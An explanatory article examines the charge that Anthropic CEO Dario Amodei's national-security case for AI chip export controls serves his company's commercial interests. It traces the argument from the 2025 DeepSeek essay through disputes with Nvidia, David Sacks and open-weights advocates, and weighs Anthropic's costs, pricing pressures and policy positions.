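# The self-interest charge against Dario Amodei's case for chip export controls

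## What did Amodei's essay argue, and what did it ask for?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of 29 January 2025, Dario Amodei argued on national security grounds that the United States should tighten its limits on the sale of AI chips to China. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Critics reply that the limits also protect Anthropic's business, and some say this is why he wants them. *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America*, a Washington Examiner article, made the point in passing when it said that Anthropic had lobbied for controls on Nvidia chips, "which their competitors rely on for their AI products".

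Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods to certain countries or require the seller to get a licence first. The American rules in this dispute cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The chips supply compute, the computing power a company needs to train and run a model. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, use tens of thousands of chips.

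Anthropic keeps Claude's trained parameters private and sells access to the model. DeepSeek, the Chinese company in the essay's title, releases open-weight models, meaning that it publishes their parameters so anyone can download, run and modify them. In early 2025, the press also accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, which takes much less compute than training from scratch.

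Another term in the dispute is regulatory capture. Strictly, it means that a regulator has come to serve the firms it regulates. That sense fits chip controls badly, because they regulate chip sellers such as Nvidia, and Anthropic is a buyer. More loosely, the term describes a firm that seeks rules because they will hurt its rivals more than itself, which is the sense relevant to Anthropic.

### DeepSeek and the cost of training

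In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model with a reported training cost of $5.6 million by the company's own account. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) put the model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before answering. Within a week, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT. Technology shares fell sharply, and Nvidia lost about 17% of its value.

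If a Chinese company could come close to the best American models for a few million dollars, perhaps the world needed fewer chips than investors had assumed and withholding chips from China was pointless. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published on the same day as Amodei's essay, argued that the controls might even be speeding China up, because engineers short of chips were learning to use them more efficiently.

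Amodei answers with three "dynamics" that explain training costs. The first is the scaling laws, which he and his co-founders helped document at OpenAI. Under these laws, results improve smoothly as spending on training rises. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

The second dynamic is that the whole curve shifts as researchers find more efficient methods. If a new method doubles efficiency, the 40% model costs $5 million to train instead of $10 million. Amodei claims that companies spend the savings on training a better model because a more intelligent one is worth so much to them, so total spending keeps rising while the cost of any given level of ability falls.

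The third is an occasional change in what companies scale. Until 2023 they mostly trained models on growing amounts of internet text. In 2024 they added a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to reason by practising on problems with checkable answers. This stage was so new that raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought large gains, so for a short period any company with a good base model could produce a good reasoning model cheaply. Amodei sees R1 as one such model, roughly a repeat of OpenAI's o1, and thinks V3 was the real innovation.

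Amodei guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost about a quarter as much to train. V3 was not quite as good. He puts the shortfall at about 2x on the scaling curve, meaning that V3 performed like a model trained with half the effort. That halves the expected cost again, so a training cost one-eighth of the American figure would be "on trend". He then discloses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time, cost "a few $10M's" to train. On that figure, the saving was far smaller than people implied when they compared V3's $6 million with billions for American models.

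This calculation is a little generous to Amodei because it allows a full year between the models, while he puts the gap at seven to ten months. Over that period, costs falling fourfold a year would drop by 2.2x to 3.2x, making the on-trend saving 4.5x to 6.5x. If Sonnet cost $30 million, DeepSeek's saving was fivefold, which is still about on trend. If it cost $50 million, the saving was more than eightfold, and DeepSeek was somewhat ahead. Only Anthropic knows what Sonnet cost. The fourfold rate is also less certain than it looks. Amodei's own team published an estimate of 1.68x a year in 2020, though he notes that it left out some sources of improvement and that progress has probably sped up since. At the older rate, V3 would have been well ahead of the trend. The arithmetic therefore shows that DeepSeek had not made training hundreds of times cheaper, but it does not establish that V3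 was unremarkable.

Amodei also separated the cost of one training run from the cost of running a lab. He cited press reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 Hopper-generation Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. On this account, DeepSeek was a well-supplied company with very good engineers, and its success was little evidence of what a lab could do without chips.

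### From chips to a "unipolar" world

The policy argument depends on the second dynamic. If every gain in efficiency goes into larger models, cheaper training does not make chips less important. In January 2025, Amodei expected that building AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips by then but was unsure whether China would.

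If China gets millions of chips, Amodei expects what he calls a bipolar world, in which both the United States and China have powerful AI systems. He doubts the balance would last, because China could direct more of its talent and capital to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China does not get the chips, he expects a unipolar world, at least for a while, in which only the United States and its allies have these systems. That lead might become lasting, since AI can help build better AI. He writes that well-enforced export controls are "the only thing that can prevent China from getting ...".

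A reporter at 404 Media, in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, objected that American firms were also turning AI to military use. OpenAI had already partnered with the weapons company Anduril. The objection is fair, but it does not address Amodei's point about which government he would rather see ahead. Theft is a harder problem for his case, because a lead in chips matters less if China can copy the finished model. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei conceded that keeping the best models from state spies for two years would be "quite challenging", though possible with the government's help.

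In the same interview, Amodei gave ChinaTalk a second reason for the controls that does not appear in the essay. He said a lead of more than two years was not feasible, but that with a two-year lead, American labs might spend six months making their systems safe without falling behind. If the two countries were level, neither could risk slowing down. A two-year lead is a more modest hope than the essay's "durable advantage", and the two are in tension.

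Amodei argues that the controls can work even though DeepSeek had 50,000 chips in spite of them, because they weren't designed to stop a few tens of thousands. He writes that $1 billion in trade can be hidden, but that $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion is even harder. His figures imply a price of about $20,000 a chip, so a million chips would cost $20 billion.

He then went through DeepSeek's reported stock by type. The H100 was Nvidia's standard chip of that generation. The United States had barred its sale to China from the start, so any that DeepSeek held had probably been smuggled. The H800 was a version that Nvidia made for China after the first controls of 2022, with slower links between chips to stay under the legal limit. The United States banned the H800 too in October 2023, but DeepSeek had probably bought its supply before then. The H20, a still weaker version, remained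 legal, and Amodei wrote that it should be banned.

That was the essay's only specific request, and it was a large one. The H20 is poor at training models but good at running them, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that training reasoning models had come to involve a lot of running them. H20s were also reaching China in far larger numbers than smugglers had managed. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), submitted to the Commerce Department three months later, cites press reports that Nvidia shipped a million H20s to China in 2024, worth $12 billion, and that Chinese firms then ordered 1.3 million more. Whether China would get "millions of chips" therefore depended as much on which exports Washington allowed as on smuggling.

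### Anthropic's place in the essay

In the second paragraph, Amodei says he will not discuss whether DeepSeek threatens American firms "like Anthropic", his own company, although he thinks many claims that it does are greatly overstated. He denies that the controls are "a way to duck the competition" with China, and adds that companies in democracies must in the end have better models. He takes no position on the reports of distillation.

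Amodei does, however, compare Claude with DeepSeek. He writes that Claude is "extremely good at coding" and has a well-designed way of dealing with people, and that on these and some other tasks "there's just no comparison with DeepSeek". A critic can point out that this is advertising in an essay about national security. But the comparison also weakens the self-interest charge, since a company that sees no serious rival has less reason to want one held back. Amodei never says whether a shortage of chips in China would help Anthropic sell Claude.

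Amodei also doesn't mention that DeepSeek's models are open-weight. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who linked to the essay on his blog the day it came out, noted the omission and said open weights set DeepSeek apart from both OpenAI and Anthropic. This bears on the self-interest charge because a free download competes with a paid service. When ChinaTalk asked him about open weights, Amodei called them mostly "a red herring" because someone still has to pay to run the model. He added that, in his experience, 80 to 90% of what makes a competitor dangerous is how strong its model is. His answer is specific, but he has a commercial interest in the market he is describing.

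In a footnote, Amodei says he does not want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI. He told ChinaTalk that American companies could provide these benefits by renting their models to Chinese customers for drug research or energy production, while blocking requests about weapons.

### The position before DeepSeek's R1

Amodei held this view before the week of the market panic. In Senate testimony in 2023, Fox News reported, he asked for limits on the export of equipment that helps people develop AI, and said that the country "must secure the AI supply chain".

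He developed the idea in October 2024 in "Machines of Loving Grace", a long essay mostly about the good that AI could do. It proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would keep ahead by scaling up quickly and by "blocking or delaying adversaries' access to key resources like chips and semiconductor equipment". The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, until its rivals found it better to join than to compete. The physicist Max Tegmark quoted the passage that month in *The Hopium Wars* to attack it. He thought that nobody could win a race to build uncontrollable machines. He also wondered whether the call to scale quickly came from a self-serving wish to avoid regulation. A form of the self-interest charge therefore already existed, though it was directed more at the race than at chip controls.

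*Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), a Wall Street Journal op-ed addressed to the incoming administration, appeared on 6 January 2025, two weeks before R1. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, when the controls began. He and Amodei warned that Chinese firms were using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import American chips. They proposed selling to such countries only if the data centres met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts, and keeping the largest centres in the United States and its closest partners. They answered the objection that buyers would turn to Chinese chips by arguing that Huawei's were substantially worse and that Huawei seemed unable to make enough even for China.

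These dates show that R1 did not prompt the argument. Commercial interest could still have played a part, because Anthropic was selling Claude throughout, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that his company had been watching DeepSeek for over a year as the likely leader in China. He has kept the same position since. In January 2026, when the United States was moving to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a stronger chip than the H20, he compared the sale to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

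### The requests of April 2025

Anthropic turned the argument into detailed advice on 29 April 2025, when it commented on the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January to govern the sale of AI chips worldwide. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) explains that the rule placed few restrictions on close allies (Tier 1), limited the number of chips most other countries could buy (Tier 2), and set strict controls on adversaries (Tier 3). The rule was due to take effect on 15 May. Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep and strengthen it, and not to pause it while making changes.

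Anthropic's most concrete proposal was to lower the limit on chip orders exempt from licensing. A buyer in a Tier 2 country could order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million, without a licence, and the order did not count against the country's cap. Smugglers could therefore split a large purchase into several orders below the limit. Anthropic did not name a new figure and proposed that the government's End-User Review Committee choose one. But it also wanted Tier 2 countries with secure data centres to be able to obtain more chips if their governments signed agreements against smuggling. It asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights" and more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls. It applauded the administration's recent move against the H20, which Amodei had called for in January.

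The submission is less purely about security than the essay. Anthropic argued that the rule would ensure that new data centres were built "in America and by American firms", and warned that AI infrastructure might otherwise follow the same path as solar panels and batteries, which Americans invented but China now makes. It also noted that a chip shortage was holding back American labs, a group that includes Anthropic.

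Anthropic's evidence on smuggling was uneven. The strongest case was a $390 million fraud prosecution in Singapore over servers with Nvidia chips, allegedly bound for DeepSeek. Another involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $230 each, a hundredth of the price of an H100. Anthropic also mentioned processors hidden in a false pregnancy bump and others packed with live lobsters, and Nvidia soon attacked these stories in public. The article Anthropic cited for the pregnancy bump story was about Intel processors for ordinary computers.

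## Who says the case serves Anthropic, and how has the company answered?

Critics who say that the security case serves Anthropic can mean three different things, often without distinguishing them. They may mean only that Anthropic benefits from the rules it asks for, a claim about markets that could be true even if its leaders never thought about profit. They may mean that Anthropic asks for the rules because it benefits. To support that claim about motive, a critic needs some sign that Amodei would argue differently if opposing the rules were more profitable. Or they may mean that Anthropic is capturing the regulator, a claim that requires evidence that officials write or enforce the rules to suit the company.

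Different critics also object to different proposals. Amodei has asked for chip controls, safety rules for American labs and, more recently, action against distillation. Much of the criticism quoted against him on chips was originally about something other than chips.

### The first reactions to the essay

Just after Amodei's essay came out, Gary Marcus wrote in *AI Geopolitics debate! My conversation with China's Victor Gao* that Amodei was urging "export controls that would help his company". Marcus is an author and founder of AI startups who has long doubted that larger language models will lead to general intelligence. He thought Amodei's biggest advantage was having more chips and said he understood "him wanting to prosecute that advantage", which hints at a motive as well as a benefit. But Anthropic shares that advantage with OpenAI and Google, and Marcus did not say why the controls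 would help Anthropic in particular.

He spent more of the post on whether Amodei was right. He agreed that American labs would soon have found DeepSeek's savings themselves. He doubted that the best algorithm would need millions of chips and, like Brookings, suspected the controls might have backfired. He also offered Amodei a $100,000 bet that AI smarter than almost all humans would not exist by the end of 2027.

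An advocate of open models made a different complaint in *Why we (don't) need export control*, posted on 1 February 2025 on the community pages of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The post pointed out that DeepSeek had published its methods for anyone to reproduce, while Anthropic kept Claude closed. It argued that Amodei's choice between a unipolar and a bipolar world left out a third possibility, in which open models spread the technology among many countries. It also warned of a precedent, since Washington might restrict Europe as well if a European company were the next to threaten the American lead. This objection depends little on Anthropic's profits, because it is to a few closed American companies controlling AI.

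### Nvidia and Jensen Huang

Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, attacked Anthropic over its April 2025 advice on the Diffusion Rule. Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* that a spokesperson said American firms should "rise to the challenge" instead of telling "tall tales" about smugglers with baby bumps and live lobsters. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". This is close to the claim of regulatory capture, applied directly to export controls. However, Nolan reports no evidence from Nvidia that officials were doing Anthropic's bidding.

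Anthropic replied that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company", defending itself and implicitly criticising Nvidia. In the reply, Anthropic did not deny that it would benefit, and in effect treated the question as irrelevant.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made his best-known remarks about Amodei on 11 June 2025 at the VivaTech trade show in Paris. Amodei had predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Asked about jobs, Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario*). Huang said Amodei thinks AI is "so scary that only they should do it", so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs, "which explains why they should be the ...". Huang wanted companies to develop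 AI in the open. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and an advocate of open models, echoed him.

Anthropic answered that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he had called for a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too. Amodei replied himself on the Big Technology podcast on 30 July. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, quotes his response to the claim that he wants to control the industry because he thinks he alone can build AI safely: "That's the most outrageous lie I've ever heard." Amodei said he felt the urgency of AI's benefits because his father had died in 2006 of an illness that doctors learned to cure in most cases only a few years later. He wanted to see "more people willing to go against their interest".

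Huang had quoted nothing to support his reading of Amodei, so the denial is fair on that point, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic gains from export controls. Nvidia's response to the podcast made a different accusation, that Amodei was "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Anthropic answered by repeating its May statement about chips.

### Sacks and the state AI laws

David Sacks, a technology investor, made the most quoted version of the charge while he was the White House AI and crypto czar. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, shared an essay arguing that too many people pretend AI cannot threaten humanity. By the next day Sacks had replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also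 quotes his explanation that he held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Sacks's complaint was about state AI laws, not chips. The White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on such laws, which Anthropic opposed as "too blunt". Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) recounts that Anthropic endorsed a California AI bill after the moratorium failed. Axios thought both sides could be accused of hypocrisy, since Sacks and others on the White House AI team also came from moneyed Silicon Valley interests. Clark defended the policy by comparing it to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft, and asked "why not AI?", The Decoder reported.

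Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, vouched for Anthropic's sincerity. He called the company "one of the good guys" and said that it, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were trying to deploy AI safely. Hoffman acknowledged that Greylock has invested in Anthropic. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman as a funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and that neither man discussed who gains from state AI laws.

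Albergotti (2025) offered a more detached defence in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. After years of judging corporate spin as a journalist, he concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but called the company hypocritical because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem while building the technology itself.

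Amodei (2025) gave the fullest reply on 21 October, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. The California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so the law covered Anthropic but exempted the startups Sacks was worried about. Amodei added that he would have preferred one federal standard, and that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strike out the moratorium.

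He also argued that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". This answers the claim about motive by appealing to Anthropic's commercial interest. The argument holds for startups that build on Claude, but a startup that builds on a free open-weight model is a lost customer, and one that releases such a model is a competitor.

Amodei then brought up chips himself, writing that the real danger to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips". He also mentioned that Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

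Sacks does not appear to have said publicly that Anthropic supports chip controls to make money. He came closest in January 2026, when the House was considering the AI Overwatch Act, which would give two congressional committees 30 days to review, and possibly block, licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Sacks opposed the bill and reposted a claim that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staffers were orchestrating it to undermine the president, and that Amodei had hired former Biden staffers to push it. "Correct," Sacks wrote, according to Reuters. The post alleged a political motive rather than a commercial one. Anthropic declined to comment, but Amodei lobbied openly on the issue. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) describes his meetings on 10 February with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and with Elizabeth Warren, its leading Democrat.

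At least one hostile commentator accused Amodei of self-interest over AI regulation but not over chip export controls. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* attributed his calls for regulation to "a rent-seeking desire to erect barriers to entry". It called his concern about China "valid" and argued only that export controls were the wrong answer to it.

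### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

Before the next round of the dispute, Sacks changed jobs. Reuters reported that he stepped down as czar on 26 March 2026 to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a federal advisory committee. The press still sometimes called him a White House AI adviser.

On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Six days later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which Moonshot denied. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, backed Kratsios and called the activity "IP theft and industrial espionage". Administration officials had proposed restricting Chinese open models several times, but colleagues who feared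 the effect on innovation had blocked each proposal.

Sacks made the claim about motive in its plainest form, though he was talking about open models. On the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts, he argued that if Washington labelled Chinese open models as stolen property, it would scare American developers away from models they could legally download and adapt. He gave the examples of Thinking Machines and Cursor, two American startups that had built on Kimi K2.5. Benzinga's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". In a post on X, he accused the top closed labs of looking to Washington to "eliminate their open-source competition".

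On 24 July Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accepted that nobody can recall a model after its release, but said that defending against cyberattacks requires models as capable as the attackers'. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation as a normal technique. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) called this the one surprise in the letter. Fortune (2026) counted 25 companies on the first day, and Microsoft reported that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

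Anthropic had not signed the letter supporting open-weight AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) said that a company's business model helps predict its position, because Nvidia gains from every extra model that needs chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on closed models. But OpenAI and Google, which also sell mostly closed models, signed over the first weekend. Reliance on closed models therefore cannot be the whole reason Anthropic refused, although the other two signed late and the letter committed them to nothing.

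Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and he called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help with either of his two main fears.

Amodei fears most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether the weights are open does not matter to that threat, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their makers did not intend. He thinks open weights may add to these dangers,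 because developers cannot easily monitor or withdraw the models. But legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. A ban on their use of open models, he conceded, "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal".

In place of a ban he asked for three things:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and other workarounds.
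- It should act against "industrial-scale" distillation, which he said lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would otherwise allow and come within a few months of the American frontier.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The testing would have to be global to work, and he thought China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons.

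Amodei's concession covers only the ban, which he rejects. He does not say whether the measures he supports would also protect American companies from competition, but by his own reasoning the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation would. He expects a shortage of chips to stop China from building more powerful models than the United States, and a crackdown on distillation to remove a cheap way of catching up. Chinese models that fall behind are weaker rivals to Claude as well as a smaller military threat. Safety testing does not single out open models, but it could be harder on them if, as he says, their makers have less control over misuse. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* concluded that he wanted Washington to regulate the "chokepoints" that determine how powerful open models can become. None of this shows that competition is his reason.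 He made the same request about chips in January 2025. He took no position on distillation in the essay, and was now asking for a crackdown after the White House had named his own company's model as the victim.

He agreed with much of the letter, including its call to address concerns about distillation through targeted legal and commercial rules. He disputed its claim that wide access helps defenders. He feared that in biology, a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to deploy.

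Sacks was unmoved. He wrote that Anthropic considers itself "entitled to train for free on all the world's output" while objecting when others train on Claude's, and called the hypocrisy "breathtaking". His question about consistency is fair, but it does not settle whether distillation helps China's military. Ted Underwood, a University of Illinois professor who studies AI, wrote that he respected Anthropic's candour but did not agree with the geopolitics "at all", because the line between democracies and autocracies is less clear than Amodei pretends.

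### Large labs and small ones

In August the investor Gavin Baker said on All-In that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks noted that Amodei had not denied it himself, and repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Kahn (2026) explains in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks is accusing Anthropic of using fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet and that shut out startups and open models.

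Amodei replied in a long post on X in the middle of the month. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He said many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or spending on training, or applied only to the most advanced models. SB 53 does include such an exemption. But his defence is about safety rules for AI developers, and chip controls do not exempt small Chinese labs.

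Sacks replied mostly about the effects of regulation. He wrote that a "DMV for AI", named after the state offices that license American drivers, would make models wait for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, which would not accept the same limits. He said Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation. He wrote that large restaurant chains probably find safety rules easier to meet than small ones do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks was arguing by September that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies.

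Dave Karpf has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responds to an essay from the same month in which Amodei proposed slowing AI development. "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying," Karpf writes, but he thinks that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that Anthropic will revise them if they get in its way. His first reason is that Amodei wants the government to require testing and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which gives it an advantage over its rivals. His second is that Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs, which Karpf compares to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. Without government enforcement, he argues, the evaluators would either be outmatched or end up applying for jobs at the companies they check.

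Karpf describes two benefits, an edge over competitors and an escape from tougher oversight. Neither depends on what Amodei privately wants, so testimony that he means well does not answer Karpf's argument. But Karpf was writing about safety rules, and his argument does not easily extend to chip controls, which the government already enforces.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, has also made the charge. He warned in September that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, though he said he was still proud to back the company. He might gain from such an oligopoly as a shareholder, so he is a more persuasive witness on this point than Nvidia. In October, Doescher (2026) tied the charge to Anthropic's finances in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic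 to stay on top*, arguing that unless its revenue kept growing at the same extraordinary rate, the company "cannot afford for AI to lose its effective oligopoly".

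## What does Anthropic gain or lose, and has government followed its advice?

Chip controls could raise Anthropic's profits by holding back the Chinese labs whose cheap open-weight models push prices down, and by leaving more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic.

### Cheap Chinese models

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it charged $3 per million tokens (roughly, fragments of words) that customers sent to the model and $15 per million the model produced. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task in its main benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well for $1.80, and Claude Fable 5 did slightly better for $2.75. On long office tasks, however, K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026).

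Moonshot followed in October with K3.1 Pro, at $2 and $10 per million tokens. Willison (2026) noted in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* that this was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, costs $8 and $40.

But American companies undercut Anthropic too, so it would be under pressure to cut prices even if every Chinese lab closed. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Fable 5 for $1.04 a task. In a comparison that Willison reproduced in the autumn, a full run of the Artificial Analysis benchmark cost $13,129 with Claude Fable 5.1, $8,708 with Opus 5.5, $5,324 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, $3,658 with Kimi K3 and $2,407 with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Gemini price was introductory, and Google planned to double it in December.

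Chip controls also do little about a Chinese model that has already been released. American hosting companies can download K3 and run it on chips they bought legally. Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, named two such companies, Baseten and Fireworks, among the businesses already profiting from cheap Chinese models. The controls can limit how many customers Moonshot serves itself and how good a model it can train next. Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new customers within days of K3's release. Anthropic's gain would therefore come slowly, and only if a shortage of chips produces weaker models.

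### Chips for American buyers

Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. The company spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026, out of revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Forlini's report on the prospectus for its stock market listing (*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). At that rate, a 5% fall in the price of compute would save Anthropic $280 million a quarter.

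Most of the chips China wants to buy are Nvidia's, and Anthropic relies on them less than its size suggests. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five of Google's chips. By comparison, the Memphis data centre Anthropic rents from Elon Musk's xAI has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and draws 0.3 gigawatts, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

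The Nvidia share is growing, though. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed contracts worth up to $120.5 billion with Musk's SpaceX for compute that runs on Nvidia chips. That is a little over a fifth of the $542 billion to $567 billion Anthropic has committed to spend, if the total includes those contracts. Chinese orders for Nvidia chips could also raise the price of Google's and Amazon's chips, because all three companies compete for space in the same Taiwanese factories.

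Euronews (2026) cited a Reuters report that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips for 2026, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. But when the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell them, it set conditions that protected American buyers. Newsday reported that Nvidia had to show that supply at home was adequate and could sell China no more than half as many as American customers bought. Few H200s reached China in the first half of 2026 anyway, so the sales can't have reduced Anthropic's compute by much. Anthropic itself described the controls to investors as a risk, warning that further changes in export policy could affect the terms and price of computing power, according to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026).

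### Does profit predict what Anthropic supports?

If Anthropic chose which policies to support for profit, it would push hardest for the ones that hurt its rivals most. The table lists the likely effects of the four disputed measures.

| Measure | Who bears the cost | Gain on Chinese rivals? | Gain on OpenAI and Google? | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Nvidia, AMD, Chinese labs | Yes, over time | Little | Supports |
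| Action against distillation | Chinese labs, and users of their models | Yes | Little, unless labs copy Claude more than other models | Supports |
| Ban on open-weight models | American startups, open-model developers | Yes, at once | Some, since both also release open models | Opposes |
| Mandatory safety testing | Frontier labs, including Anthropic | No, unless it binds Chinese labs | Perhaps, if Anthropic is better prepared | Supports |

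Anthropic opposes a ban on Chinese models, the measure a company worried about prices should want most. Weber and Renbarger describe users of every kind who feared that losing those models would force them to pay far more. But supporting a ban would have hurt Anthropic's business, because more than 200 startups and investors were forming a Little Tech Alliance to fight one, and such companies are Anthropic's customers. Its opposition counts against the motive claim, but a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice.

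Anthropic's support for mandatory testing is hard to explain as an attempt to gain an advantage over Chinese labs. In June 2026 it proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* pointed out that American regulators can't directly stop a Chinese lab from releasing its weights. The rule could delay Claude while its Chinese competitors went ahead. Any commercial benefit would have to come from an advantage over other American labs, which is the benefit Karpf alleged.

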